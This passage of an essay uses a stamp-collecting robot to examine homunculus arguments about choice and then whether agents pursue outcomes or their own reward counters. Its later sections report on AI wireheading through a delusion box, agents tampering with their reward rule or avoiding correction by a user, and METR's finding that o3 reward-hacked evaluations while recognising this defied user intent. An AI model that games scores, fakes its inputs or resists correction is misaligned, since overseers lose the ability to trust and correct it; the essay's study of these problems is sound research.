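The fourth action ties with the second. The difference is zero, which begins with 0, so nothing gets copied and the earlier action wins. If the programmer had subtracted BEST from the prediction, and copied unless the answer was negative, the robot would have taken the envelope. An intentional explanation can't account for the trade, because the robot wanted stamps and either action would have left it with five. The robot traded because of the order of the list and the wiring.

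Nothing in step 4 refers to stamps. The same circuit would work for a bottle cap collector, or for a rival program that valued its own register. The robot collects stamps because of step 3, where the program calculates how many stamps the robot would have after each action.

### Whether "predicts" and "represents" bring the chooser back

A critic could object that this explanation is circular. It describes the program as predicting, representing and selecting, which sound like things only somebody with a mind can do. If the explanation needs them, it still assumes the ability to choose that it was meant to explain.

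The circuit replaces "selects", and "predicts" is not much harder to replace. The program copies some numbers, adds three to one of them and reads the result. This counts as a prediction because the result matches what the robot would hold if it traded. The match depends on the trader handing over three stamps, but nothing inside the robot has to understand trading.

"Represents" is the difficult word. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) sets out an argument that he thinks troubled philosophers and psychologists for over two hundred years. According to the argument, any psychology that can explain complicated human behaviour must assume representations in the head, such as images, maps or beliefs. But nothing is a representation by itself. A map is a map only for someone who can read it, so a representation in the head needs a reader in the head. That reader must have understanding and goals,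 or it could not use what it read. The reader is therefore a homunculus, whose own understanding needs explaining in turn. The conclusion is that psychology is impossible.

Dennett calls this Hume's Problem, because the philosopher David Hume struggled with it in the eighteenth century. Hume refused to put a reader in the head, so he had to get ideas to "think for themselves". He proposed that each idea brings up the next by association, but Dennett thinks this couldn't have worked.

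Gilbert Ryle raised a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that to act intelligently is first to consult rules in your head and then to follow them. Consulting rules is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well also required consulting rules, nobody could ever begin. Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, gives a version about speaking Latin. If the instructions for speaking Latin well were separate from those for speaking Latin, speaking Latin well *well* would require yet another set, and so on. He concludes that the good speaker and the ordinary one are doing the same thing, and that the good speaker does it better.

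If we imagine something inside the robot that looks over the four predictions and sensibly chooses a five, we risk the regress, because that is a choice too.

### Teams of simpler agents

Jerry Fodor's solution begins with a story that sounds like a parody, in which a little man lives in your head and keeps a library. When you mean to tie your shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads that the left hand should take the left end of the lace. He presses a button labeled with that instruction, and wheels and levers move your hand. When he reaches the word "end", he puts the book back.

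Fodor was defending the story of the little man, though Figdor calls it farcical and takes it as ridicule. Fodor says the instructions for tying a shoe provide the explanation. The little man is a temporary ("pro tem") stand-in for the mechanisms that apply them. No psychologist could yet describe those mechanisms, and using a little man makes that ignorance explicit. Bergson defended the vital principle in much the same way, as a label for ignorance, but Fodor's label comes with instructions that someone could find to be wrong.

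The next step is to give the little man less to do. Fodor suggests that when the little man reads the instruction about the left end of the lace, he telephones a foreman in charge of grasping laces. Neither the foreman nor his workers know how to tie a shoe. Some of the workers search the incoming signals for traces of shoelace, and others bend and straighten the fingers of the left hand.

In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1974) insists that psychologists must not explain intelligence by intelligence, for instance by putting "clever homunculi" at the controls of the nervous system. He does accept stupid homunculi, and describes how a programmer uses them. The programmer starts with a task such as getting a computer to understand questions in English, and divides it among an imaginary staff of evaluators, rememberers and overseers. The programmer then splits each of their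 jobs among staff who each do less, and continues until the jobs are simple enough for a machine, such as picking the larger of two numbers.

The robot's circuit does this job in step 4. Dennett's wording still contains "pick", so the trace goes one level lower and replaces the picker with an adder, a wire and two registers.

This also suggests three conditions for stopping the regress. First, each member of a team must have a different and easier job than the agent the team replaces. Second, the series must end, after finitely many steps, at a level where we can say what every part does without mentioning choice, knowledge or purpose. Easier jobs alone don't guarantee this, because a series of agents, each half as clever as the last, would never reach zero cleverness. Third, someone who knew only the parts and their connections must be able to work out what the whole would do.

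Step 4 meets all these requirements. The column circuit responds to three voltages, and we can describe its behaviour without saying what the voltages are for. A reader who had never heard of stamps could follow the voltages and find that ACTION ends up holding 2.

The argument about representations assumes that each one needs a reader who understands it. Dennett answers that how much a reader must understand depends on what it is given. A reader given raw material, such as the pattern of light on the retina at one instant, must be very sophisticated. If earlier stages have done much of the interpreting, a far simpler reader will do. The robot's comparing circuit is a reader of the simplest kind because it receives two numbers in a fixed code. It would have to be far more sophisticated to compare two photographs of the table. As Dennett says, the simpler reader is less versatile, since a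 circuit that compares four-bit numbers can do nothing else.

In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami rejects this solution and argues that neither Dennett nor the psychologist Fred Attneave managed to reduce the homunculus. He sees neuroscientists as proxies for imaginary beings in the brain who examine the signals arriving from neurons and infer things from them. He has a point about how scientists often work. A researcher who records a neuron and works out what the animal saw is doing something that nobody inside the animal does. But a signal can have its effect without anyone observing it. An engineer may read the number in BEST off a screen, but the robot would behave the same way if she didn't, because a wire carries the voltages to where they have their effect.

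### Whether the parts have to be stupid

Figdor thinks the requirement of ever stupider parts is unnecessary. She allows that people and their neurons might do the same things, and she wants scientists to use mathematical models to find out instead of ruling it out in advance. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model of decisions, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. Volunteers press a key to report whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. In the model, noisy evidence for each answer accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and then the person responds. The model accounts for why people make more mistakes when they hurry. In 2014, researchers also used it to study fruit flies with a defect in a gene called *FoxP*, but they had to test whether it fit the flies.

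This is a good argument against settling without evidence what a neuron can do, but a weaker one against requiring that choices be explained by parts that don't choose. The process in the model keeps a noisy running total and checks whether it has passed a threshold. Neither step is deciding, so Figdor's best example of illuminating a decision relies on the kind of parts she thinks an explanation doesn't need. She also accepts that an explanation is incomplete until someone has shown how the parts at each level do what they do. If neurons decided because their own parts decide, we would still have to explain how those parts do it.

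Dennett later reconsidered how stupid the last agents are. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he still thinks the strategy is basically right, but regrets having called the agents a committee. In a computer, electricity is distributed evenly and no circuit risks going without. Neurons, he thinks, compete for the energy and raw materials they need, and those that gain more influence in their networks win. He concludes that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early".

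If neurons are small agents with needs of their own, the regress has to go down another level, but we have no reason to think it will never end. Dennett compares neurons to yeast cells and says that they are certainly not conscious in any rich sense. How a yeast cell takes in sugar is a question for chemists, and molecules don't compete for anything in the sense that needs explaining. His change of mind does affect the robot's value as a model of a brain, because a circuit in which each part does its one job whatever happens may be a poor guide to tissue in which the parts can lose out and die.

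### Angry atoms

The robot's program consists only of physical events, but saying just that would have explained no more than the philosophers did. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Angry Atoms*, on the site Read the Sequences, by imagining a hunter-gatherer who knows nothing about writing, neurons or computing and is told that people are made of tiny billiard balls. The hunter-gatherer can easily see how billiard balls could make up a hand, because both push things. But an angry man may wait until night and put scorpions in an enemy's tent, and the hunter-gatherer can't see how balls could do that unless they were angry themselves.

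Telling him that wine can make people angry wouldn't help, because he could reply that wine contains a "potency of angerness", which is Molière's dormitive virtue again. Telling him about neurons that process information wouldn't help much either. Yudkowsky says that unless someone describes the processing, the word "neurons" just inserts an unexplained rule that leads from billiard balls to thoughts.

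Leibniz was in a similar position in 1714. In a thought experiment Figdor quotes, he imagined a thinking machine so large that you could walk around in it. He said you would find parts pushing one another, but never anything to explain a perception. A visitor to a giant version of the robot's comparing circuit would also see only parts pushing one another, but a visitor who understood subtraction could work out what the parts were doing. Dennett adds that before computers, proposals involving huge numbers of small steps would have seemed hopelessly slow and cumbersome, so theorists hardly considered them.

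The hunter-gatherer lacks the idea of a search. Yudkowsky's example is a chess program. For each move it could make, the program works out the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the last positions it reaches, perhaps by counting the pieces, and then works backwards. On the opponent's turns it uses the reply with the lowest score, and on its own turns it uses the move with the highest.

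Suppose the program's queen, worth nine points, can take a pawn, worth one, but another pawn could then capture the queen. The program ends up one point ahead if the opponent overlooks this capture and eight points behind otherwise. Suppose also that a quiet move with the queen leaves the score level whatever the opponent does.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Overlook the queen | +1 |
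| Take the pawn | Capture the queen | −8 |
| Quiet move | Any | 0 |

The worst result of taking the pawn is −8 and that of the quiet move is 0, so the program makes the quiet move. A program that calculated no further than its own move would have taken the pawn. This program used only a subtraction, a test of sign and a copy, repeated many times, with the test reversed for the opponent's turns, though to a spectator it looks as if it saw a trap and avoided it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose transistors didn't need little chess pieces carved on them.

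He doesn't claim that anyone can picture the whole route from transistors to chess, since there are too many transistors and moves. His example also covers only angry behaviour, not what anger feels like. The same limit applies to the stamp collector. The trace explains what the robot does, and it would be the same whether or not being the robot felt like something.

### Explaining and explaining away

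Like Popper with his example of cars and cheese, Dennett warns against "explaining away", or treating an explanation of something as proof that it never existed. If a computer can't really think because it only does arithmetic, then it can't really do arithmetic either, because it only opens and closes switches. Yet computers guide rockets and win at chess.

Sometimes, though, an explanation does unmask something. Dennett quotes a description of the *Sphex* wasp, which paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. One experimenter did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. (Wasps are not always so rigid. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre,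 who did the experiment in the nineteenth century, also found a colony whose wasps caught on after two or three rounds.)

According to Dennett, an explanation debunks apparent cleverness by being simple. If Skinner had explained a pigeon's trick with hundreds of pages about complex inner machinery, his students would still have thought the pigeon was clever.

By that standard our robot may not count as choosing, because its program has only five steps. But a simple explanation mattered in the wasp's case because it showed that she would fail where a sensible creature would succeed. If someone removes the trader while the robot is moving towards him, the next sensor reading changes the model, the prediction for trading falls to 2, and the robot takes the envelope. The robot does respond to what its actions would achieve, but only in the few situations its model can describe. Outside them it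 would behave much like the wasp. If the trader started giving out forged stamps and the model had no entry for forgeries, the robot would trade with him forty times.

### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle would object to the trace at a different point. In a 1990 lecture, "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?", he argued that a thing computes only relative to an observer. A circuit has voltages, and a person decides to treat some as 1 and others as 0. With enough freedom in assigning meanings, he said, the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the steps of the program. He thought this defeated the idea of explaining an agent as a team of ever simpler agents. Even the simplest agent works with 1s and 0s, which exist only for someone who interprets the voltages that way, so there is still a homunculus outside the system.

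The part about the wall is easier to answer. In 1996 the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that someone can construct such an interpretation only by running the program first and then pairing its steps with whatever the molecules did. The trivial utility function *u* had the same fault, since the theorist could write it down only after seeing the burglary. Copeland also required an interpretation to hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. If the envelope had contained six stamps, the robot's ACTION register would have ended up holding 4, but nobody can say what the molecules in the wall would have done differently.

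Searle is right, however, that the function a circuit computes can depend on how we label its voltages. For example, a circuit's output might be high only when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1, the circuit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it an AND gate. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same circuit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate.

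But the robot trades its bottle caps whichever labelling we use. We could explain why the arm moved as it did entirely in terms of voltages, from the sensors to the motors, without mentioning numbers. Calling one stage a subtraction makes the explanation short enough to follow. Searle's objection therefore concerns whether the robot's memory is really about stamps or we only interpret it that way, and we can't settle that with a trace. Dennett answers that it may not matter to the explanation. If data in a computer are only pseudo-representations, then the success of such programs suggests that pseudo-representations are enough for psychology too.

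### Bennett and Hacker on the whole animal

In 2003 the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy" (from the Greek for "part"), which is applying psychological words to parts of an animal when those words make sense only for the whole animal. On their view, saying that a woman's brain sees, decides or remembers, rather than the woman herself, is nonsense, and so neither true nor false. They were following Wittgenstein, who held that we can say something sees or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one.

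As Figdor reports, Dennett replied that when theorists apply psychological words to parts, they mean something weaker, a "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" version of the ability. Figdor objects that Dennett is assuming from the start that the words change their meaning. She prefers to deny that any rule forbids applying them to parts, since scientists in many fields ascribe memory to things ranging from molecules to institutions. Sober notes that Dennett had once called it a category mistake to apply words like "see" and "want" to parts of a person. Sober thinks that is wrong if clever homunculi are conceivable, and they seem to be, since we can imagine surgeons finding one.

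Bennett and Hacker may have a good case against a textbook in which the visual cortex "decides" what it is looking at, because a reader may mistake the word for an explanation. Their case against the trace is much weaker, because "The comparing circuit picks the larger number" was a convenience, and the version with voltages does without it. Under both their rule and the demand for reduction, the parts of a chooser don't choose, though Bennett and Hacker say so because of what the word means and Soares because he wants an explanation. They might still disagree with him about the whole robot, which is not an animal and behaves like one only in a limited way.

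### Where the model, the list and the stamps come from

The five steps left out how the robot recognises a loose stamp. Its camera delivers only the brightness and colour of perhaps a million points, and some routine has to turn these into the number 1 under "stamps on the table". By Dennett's trade-off, the comparing circuit could be so simple because this routine did the difficult work. The routine also determines what the robot collects. If it counts luggage labels as stamps, the robot collects luggage labels too. In our version the routine is still one of Fodor's little men, a placeholder for a mechanism that the trace doesn't describe. Engineers have built programs that recognise objects in pictures by multiplying and adding very many numbers, so there is no reason to think a mechanism couldn't replace the little man here.

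Whoever wrote the list of actions also made choices, leaving out waving at the trader and countless other things the arm could do. With four actions, planning two turns ahead means checking 16 sequences, and planning ten turns ahead means checking more than a million. A robot that considered every possible movement of its joints would never finish step 5. Dennett quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who thought that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. The trace describes how the robot chooses among actions, but somebody else made up the list.

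The model also has to stay accurate as the robot acts. Each action comes with a list of changes, and the program assumes that everything else stays as it was. That works when the model has half a dozen entries, but in a real room the robot might bump the table on its way to the trader and knock the loose stamp into a drain. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the frame problem. A creature with many beliefs about the world has to revise a lot of them whenever it acts, including beliefs about things it can't see at the time. If it has to do this by drawing inferences from everything it believes, Dennett says, there are too many possible inferences for it to handle. In 1978, he thought that solving the problem might require a radically different idea of belief and reasoning.

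For this robot, we can say that a programmer supplied the recognition routine, the action list and the model. That can't be the general answer, because a programmer also chooses. Dennett counts appeals to an intelligent Creator, like appeals to clever homunculi, as explaining intelligence by intelligence.

Dennett proposes a different origin for choice in animals. Some creatures have fixed responses, and natural selection preserves those whose responses happen to suit their surroundings. Others can change their responses. Among these, selection favours creatures in which events such as eating make the behaviour that preceded them more likely to recur. These creatures can learn only by trying things out, which is slow and sometimes fatal. A mutation might then give a creature what Dennett calls an inner environment, a region of the brain that interacts with the control of actions the creature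 has not yet carried out. This region would be useless or harmful in most such mutants, but in a few it would, by chance, tend to strengthen the actions that would have worked. Those creatures could drop a bad plan without trying it, which in Popper's phrase "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

Dennett defines the inner environment without mentioning thought or purpose, so his proposal doesn't assume what it is meant to explain. He recognizes that a mechanical selector can respond only to physical features of what it sorts, so strengthening a given kind of wiring helps only if that kind usually does the same job in controlling behaviour. The inner environment need not be fixed at birth, since learning could improve it too. The proposal shows how a predictor could arise without a designer, but not that any particular animal got one that way. As evidence that such creatures would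 appear, Dennett offers only the remark "Here we are".

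## Testing whether the robot pursues stamps or its counter

The five-step program shows one way a robot could collect stamps, but the philosophers' robot might work differently. Soares grants that somebody could build one that predicts what each action would do to its own register and picks the action that leaves the highest number there. He calls this a strictly more complicated hypothesis, which makes it less likely at the outset, but he counts it as an explanation and says we can test it.

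How much more complicated the register program is than the stamp program depends on the world model. If it predicts the register by first predicting the stamps and then what the inventory sensor would report, it is slightly longer than the stamp program. But a programmer could leave out the stamps and store only how each action changes the register. That program would be as short as the stamp program, so simplicity alone is a weak reason to reject it.

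### Three stamps, or a register that reads 1,000

Suppose the robot holds two stamps and its register reads 2. Action A brings three stamps. Action B brings none, but an experimenter sets the register to 1,000 and fixes it there, so that the inventory sensor can't overwrite it. The robot's model now needs an entry for the register as well as one for the stamps. Here is what it predicts:

| Action | Predicted stamps | Predicted register |
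|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1,000 |

A program that scores predicted stamps compares 5 with 2 and outputs A. A program that scores the predicted register compares 5 with 1,000 and outputs B. The two programs differ only in which entry step 3 reads.

Without an offer like B, no amount of watching the robot choose would show which program it runs. Write *s*(*a*) for the stamps that the robot predicts after action *a*, and *r*(*a*) for the predicted register. If *r*(*a*) = *s*(*a*) for every available action, the action with the highest *s* also has the highest *r*, so both programs output it. The four actions in the earlier trace had predictions of 2, 5, 3 and 5, and either program would have traded the bottle caps. The programs would also agree if the register counted every stamp twice, because that would put the actions in the same order.

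Fooling the robot doesn't distinguish the two programs either. If someone offers it a luggage label that its model lists as a stamp, both programs predict one more stamp and a higher count, and both take the label. The test needs an offer for which the robot itself predicts that the number of stamps and the count will differ.

This makes a refusal of B harder to interpret. If the robot's model had the wrong changes stored under B, a register program might predict 2 for B and choose A, just as a stamp program would. The experimenter can check for this by making the register useful for getting stamps. Suppose a machine gives five stamps to any robot whose register reads above 500, and the robot's model includes the machine. B now leads to seven stamps and A to five, so a stamp program that correctly predicts the effect of B will choose B. A robot that refuses B without the machine but accepts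 it with the machine can evidently predict what B does to its register and isn't trying to raise the register for its own sake.

### Stampyness and micro-stampyness

In Soares's story, the experimenter first offers the robot either one stamp, or no stamps and ten added to its counter. One of the philosophers immediately predicts that it will take the ten. He deserves credit for making a prediction that could fail, but the robot takes the stamp.

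The philosophers conclude that refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter must have a "stampyness" worth more than ten stamps. They define stampyness as the robot's internal measure of how much an action would increase its stamp counter. In the example with A and B, this means refusing B adds some bonus *b* to the register, bringing it to 5 + *b*. The robot refuses if *b* is more than 995.

If *b* is a fixed amount, the theory can still be tested, because a robot that refuses 1,000 must also refuse 10 and should accept a large enough offer. The experimenter therefore tries an increase too large to write out, and the robot takes the stamp again. The philosophers reply that the stampyness of refusing must depend on how much the robot refuses, so the bonus for refusing to have the register set to *n* becomes *b*(*n*). A refusal now shows only that *b*(*n*) is greater than *n* − 5, and an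 acceptance shows only that it is not. Since the philosophers can pick each *b*(*n*) after seeing what the robot did, almost no set of choices can contradict them.

Two observations could still show whether the robot pursues stamps or its counter. Stampyness is supposed to go into a particular register, so anyone able to read that register could check whether it jumps by more than 995 when the robot turns down 1,000. (Soares's experimenter can raise the register but can't read it.) The register also has a maximum. If the experimenter offers to set it to the maximum, refusing can't leave it higher, so a robot that pursues its counter should accept or be indifferent. In the story, the robot takes the stamp before the experimenter finishes making the offer.

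The philosophers now propose a second counter, which tracks the "micro-stampyness" the robot gets at the moment it selects an action, before anyone can interfere. Their hypothesis no longer rules out any behaviour. They haven't said where the new counter is, so nobody can read it or set it, and the only evidence of an action's micro-stampyness is that the robot selected it. They can always assign 1 to the selected action and 0 to the others, which is the trivial utility function *u* again, and the same trick as the mother's micro-pleasure. If they had said where the second counter was, the experimenter could have offered to tamper with it too, and the hypothesis would have been testable again.

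### Actions treated as ends

The philosophers also treat the robot's actions as ends, as they did with the mother's jump. But saying that an agent ranks actions by how good it is to take them doesn't explain its choice, because it leaves open which actions are good. In the five-step program, an action has no score until step 3 predicts what it would lead to.

In the earlier example, when someone removed the trader, the robot took the envelope because trading would no longer bring any stamps, even though trading was still the same movement. The philosophers could say that the micro-stampyness of trading happened to drop at that moment. But if micro-stampyness rises and falls with the predicted stamps, they might as well say that the robot picks the action with the most predicted stamps.

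Designers can make a related mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix terminal goals (ends in themselves) with instrumental goals (means to an end). Suppose a designer gives the robot one point for each stamp and half a point for each bottle cap, because caps can be traded for stamps. With two stamps and twelve caps, the robot has 8 points. Trading the caps for three more stamps would leave it with 5, so it keeps the caps. Because the designer rewarded the means of getting stamps, the robot ends up with two stamps instead of five.

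### Agents that value outcomes and agents that value reward

Researchers in artificial intelligence have described both kinds of robot formally. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward as it acts, and the usual aim is to maximize the total. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined giving such an agent a "delusion box". All the agent's observations pass through the box, which the agent can program to change them.

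Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of what it observes. It can therefore set the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects from a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if we generously suppose that the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. So it will use the box once

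*P* > *Pr* + (1 − *P*), or equivalently *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If the robot expects half the maximum reward without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

Having a goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose goal depends only on its observations, also uses the box once it is confident enough and faking the right observations is quicker than getting them without the box. A robot with this fault would score the readings it expected from its inventory sensor, and would feed the sensor a false signal if it could. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn about the world from observations it wrote itself.

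So the philosophers' claim that the robot cares only about something inside it is true of some possible agents. But their argument about access doesn't explain why, because all of these agents have the same access to the world, through the same observations. They differ in what they score and in how they weigh the near future against the distant future.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an alternative called a utility agent, which assigns numbers to internal representations of the state of its environment. ("Wireheading" means seizing control of one's own reward.) Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, a utility agent would not enter the delusion box. It still computes its score from internal representations, as the philosophers insisted any robot must, but it stays out because it represents entering the box as leading to a future with few stamps in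 the inventory, however many the box might show.

The disadvantage is that designers have to write the utility function by hand. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an agent that treats the true utility function as unknown and tries to learn it, while still caring about the state of the world. Both approaches also need a decent world model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

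### When the robot can change its own scoring rule

A robot might also be able to change the rule it uses to score outcomes. Suppose Action C brings no stamps but rewrites the rule so that each stamp counts for 1,000 points. The two stamps the robot already has would then score 2,000, but under the present rule C scores only 2, while A scores 5.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that judge future outcomes by their present reward function, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at a future time *t*, *Θ*ₜ the rule in force at that time, and *k* the present. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises the expected value of

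Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ),

and the modified agent maximises the expected value of

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₖ).

Only a subscript has changed, but it is enough to make C unattractive.

Their own example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward rule initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past a user corrects the rule, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. The ordinary agent changes the rule to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all.

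An agent that judges by its present rule has no such reason to step on the tiles, but it may resist correction. If it takes into account that a new rule would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that if it instead plans as though it would keep its present rule whatever happened, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. A robot that refuses B could therefore still fight off an engineer who came to fix it.

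These results assume, among other things, that the rule affects the world only through what the agent does. If a trader dealt only with robots that valued dice, a stamp collector might get more stamps by rewriting its rule to value dice, and the change would rate higher under its present rule. Judging by the present rule also doesn't stop an agent from using a delusion box, which leaves the rule unchanged but falsifies its inputs.

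### A robot that computes neither

All of these agents predict and compare the results of their possible actions. Training by reward might produce a robot that does neither. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward works mainly by changing the agent. After a reward, the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to act the same way in similar situations.

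He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the training strengthens responses such as grabbing any rubbish in the middle of its view. If the robot later learns what the button does, its training still has given it no reason to want the button pressed. If it pressed the button itself, the main effect would be to make it press the button more often in future.

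Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. This is very close to choosing B over A, and he doesn't expect training to make reward an agent's main aim. He answers the objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward by pointing out that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without making them care about it. He adds that if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The same problem arose with the stamps and the register as long as the register matched the number of stamps.

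Suppose training with stamps left the robot with a habit of reaching for paper with a perforated edge. It would choose A, because A puts perforated paper in front of it. Refusing B therefore counts against the register program but doesn't show that the robot predicts stamps. To help distinguish this habit from prediction, the experimenter could offer the robot a choice between a blank piece of perforated paper and a plain envelope into which it has just seen someone put a stamp.

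| Offer | Scores predicted stamps | Scores predicted register | Reaches for perforated paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stamps, or register set to 1,000 | Stamps | Register | Stamps |
| Blank perforated paper, or stamp in an envelope | Envelope | Envelope | Blank paper |

Turner's argument covers less than its title suggests. He later added that it concerns methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without learning a model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs, maximises reward by definition. He also suspects that most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This suggests that people care at least a little about their own counters. He says he hadn't yet analysed language models, which learn from large amounts of text before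 anyone rewards them. These models may already have ideas about reward by then, and training could strengthen those too. So the argument shows that training by reward need not produce a reward optimiser, but leaves open how often it does.

Choosing B would also be ambiguous. If a robot happened to press the button early in training, the reward would make it more likely to do so again. It could then keep pressing it out of habit, without predicting anything about its register.

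### Models that raise the score without doing the task

Trained models do sometimes get high scores by illegitimate means, which is usually called reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports tests of an early version of OpenAI's language model o3. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks, though it may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, the model did it in roughly 30 per cent of runs, and in every run of one task. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder.

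As METR points out, the model receives no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so it had no reward to raise, even though the name makes its behaviour sound like the register program's. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward. That doesn't settle what the model computes. It might predict the score for each option and choose the highest, predict which answer would pass for a finished task, or repeat methods that worked in training without predicting a score.

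METR also asked the model about one of its plans to cheat, and all ten times it answered that the plan did not follow the user's intention. This makes it unlikely that the model had misunderstood that task, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions did follow the user's intention. A model that pursues high scores could recognize its plan as cheating, but so could one that cheats from habit, because the part of the network that answers questions about a plan may not be the part that produced it.

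More tests could narrow this down. For example, habit would be a less likely explanation if a model exploited a kind of loophole that was never rewarded in training. But more than one program can produce any given list of choices. A table pairing each offer with the robot's answer would reproduce every choice without computing anything about stamps or a register. This is why some researchers look inside trained networks instead.

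## Feedback and selection as sources of goal-directed behaviour

A robot that reaches for perforated paper out of habit does not predict whether it will get stamps or compare options, but a spectator would say it was trying to get stamps. Much simpler devices also behave as if they had a goal. A thermostat can keep a room near 20 °C all winter without containing anything like the stamp collector's list of actions.

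### A thermostat with the window open

In many older thermostats the sensor is a strip of two metals bonded together. As the strip cools, one metal shrinks more than the other, so the strip bends. Suppose that at 19 °C it bends far enough to close an electrical contact, which turns on the heater. A small magnet then holds the contact closed until the strip warms to 21 °C. The room loses one degree every ten minutes and the heater adds three, so the room warms by two when the heater is on. After an hour somebody opens a window, and the room starts losing two degrees every ten minutes.

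| Minute | Temperature | Contact | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 °C | opens | shut |
| 20 | 19 °C | closes | shut |
| 30 | 21 °C | opens | shut |
| 50 | 19 °C | closes | shut |
| 60 | 21 °C | opens | somebody opens it |
| 70 | 19 °C | closes | open |
| 90 | 21 °C | opens | open |
| 100 | 19 °C | closes | open |
| 120 | 21 °C | opens | open |

With the window shut, the heater runs for ten minutes in every thirty. With it open, the heater runs for twenty, and the temperature stays in the same range. The thermostat has no way of detecting windows. It makes up for this one because the room now cools to 19 °C sooner and takes longer to warm to 21 °C. (If the room lost more than three degrees every ten minutes, the heater would run all the time and the room would still get colder.)

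This is feedback, or control in which the measured effect of an action alters the next action. It is negative feedback because the response reduces the error. If an electrician connected an air conditioner by mistake, the feedback would be positive, because the contact would close when the room got cold, the air conditioner would make the room colder, and the contact would stay closed. The mistake shows that the thermostat has nothing like step 3 of the stamp collector's program, since a device that predicted the effect of closing the contact would have left it open.

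Nothing in the thermostat describes a room at 20 °C. You could say that the contact's position represents the goal because turning the dial moves it, but the strip would bend in the same way if the manufacturer had fixed the contact in place and left off the dial.

### Purpose as the correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used negative feedback to define purpose. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to a wartime project in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between the present state and the goal.

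"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A clock doesn't qualify, although somebody made it for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by how far the object still is from its goal. People had distrusted teleology because it seemed to require later events to cause earlier ones. A torpedo that steers by sound doesn't require this, since it turns in response to the sound reaching it now, whether or not it ever hits a ship.

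Feedback can also increase an error. Suppose a torpedo is 8 degrees off course and each correction subtracts *k* times the error, so that an error *e* becomes (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is 0.5, the errors run 8, 4, 2, 1. If *k* is 1.5, the torpedo overshoots but settles down, with errors of 8, −4, 2, −1. If *k* is 2.5, the errors run 8, −12, 18, −27, and the torpedo swings further off course each time. The error shrinks only when *k* is between 0 and 2.

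Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in voluntary movement. Knowing that the patient wants a drink gives no reason to expect the spill, since a healthy person carrying the glass to his mouth wants one too.

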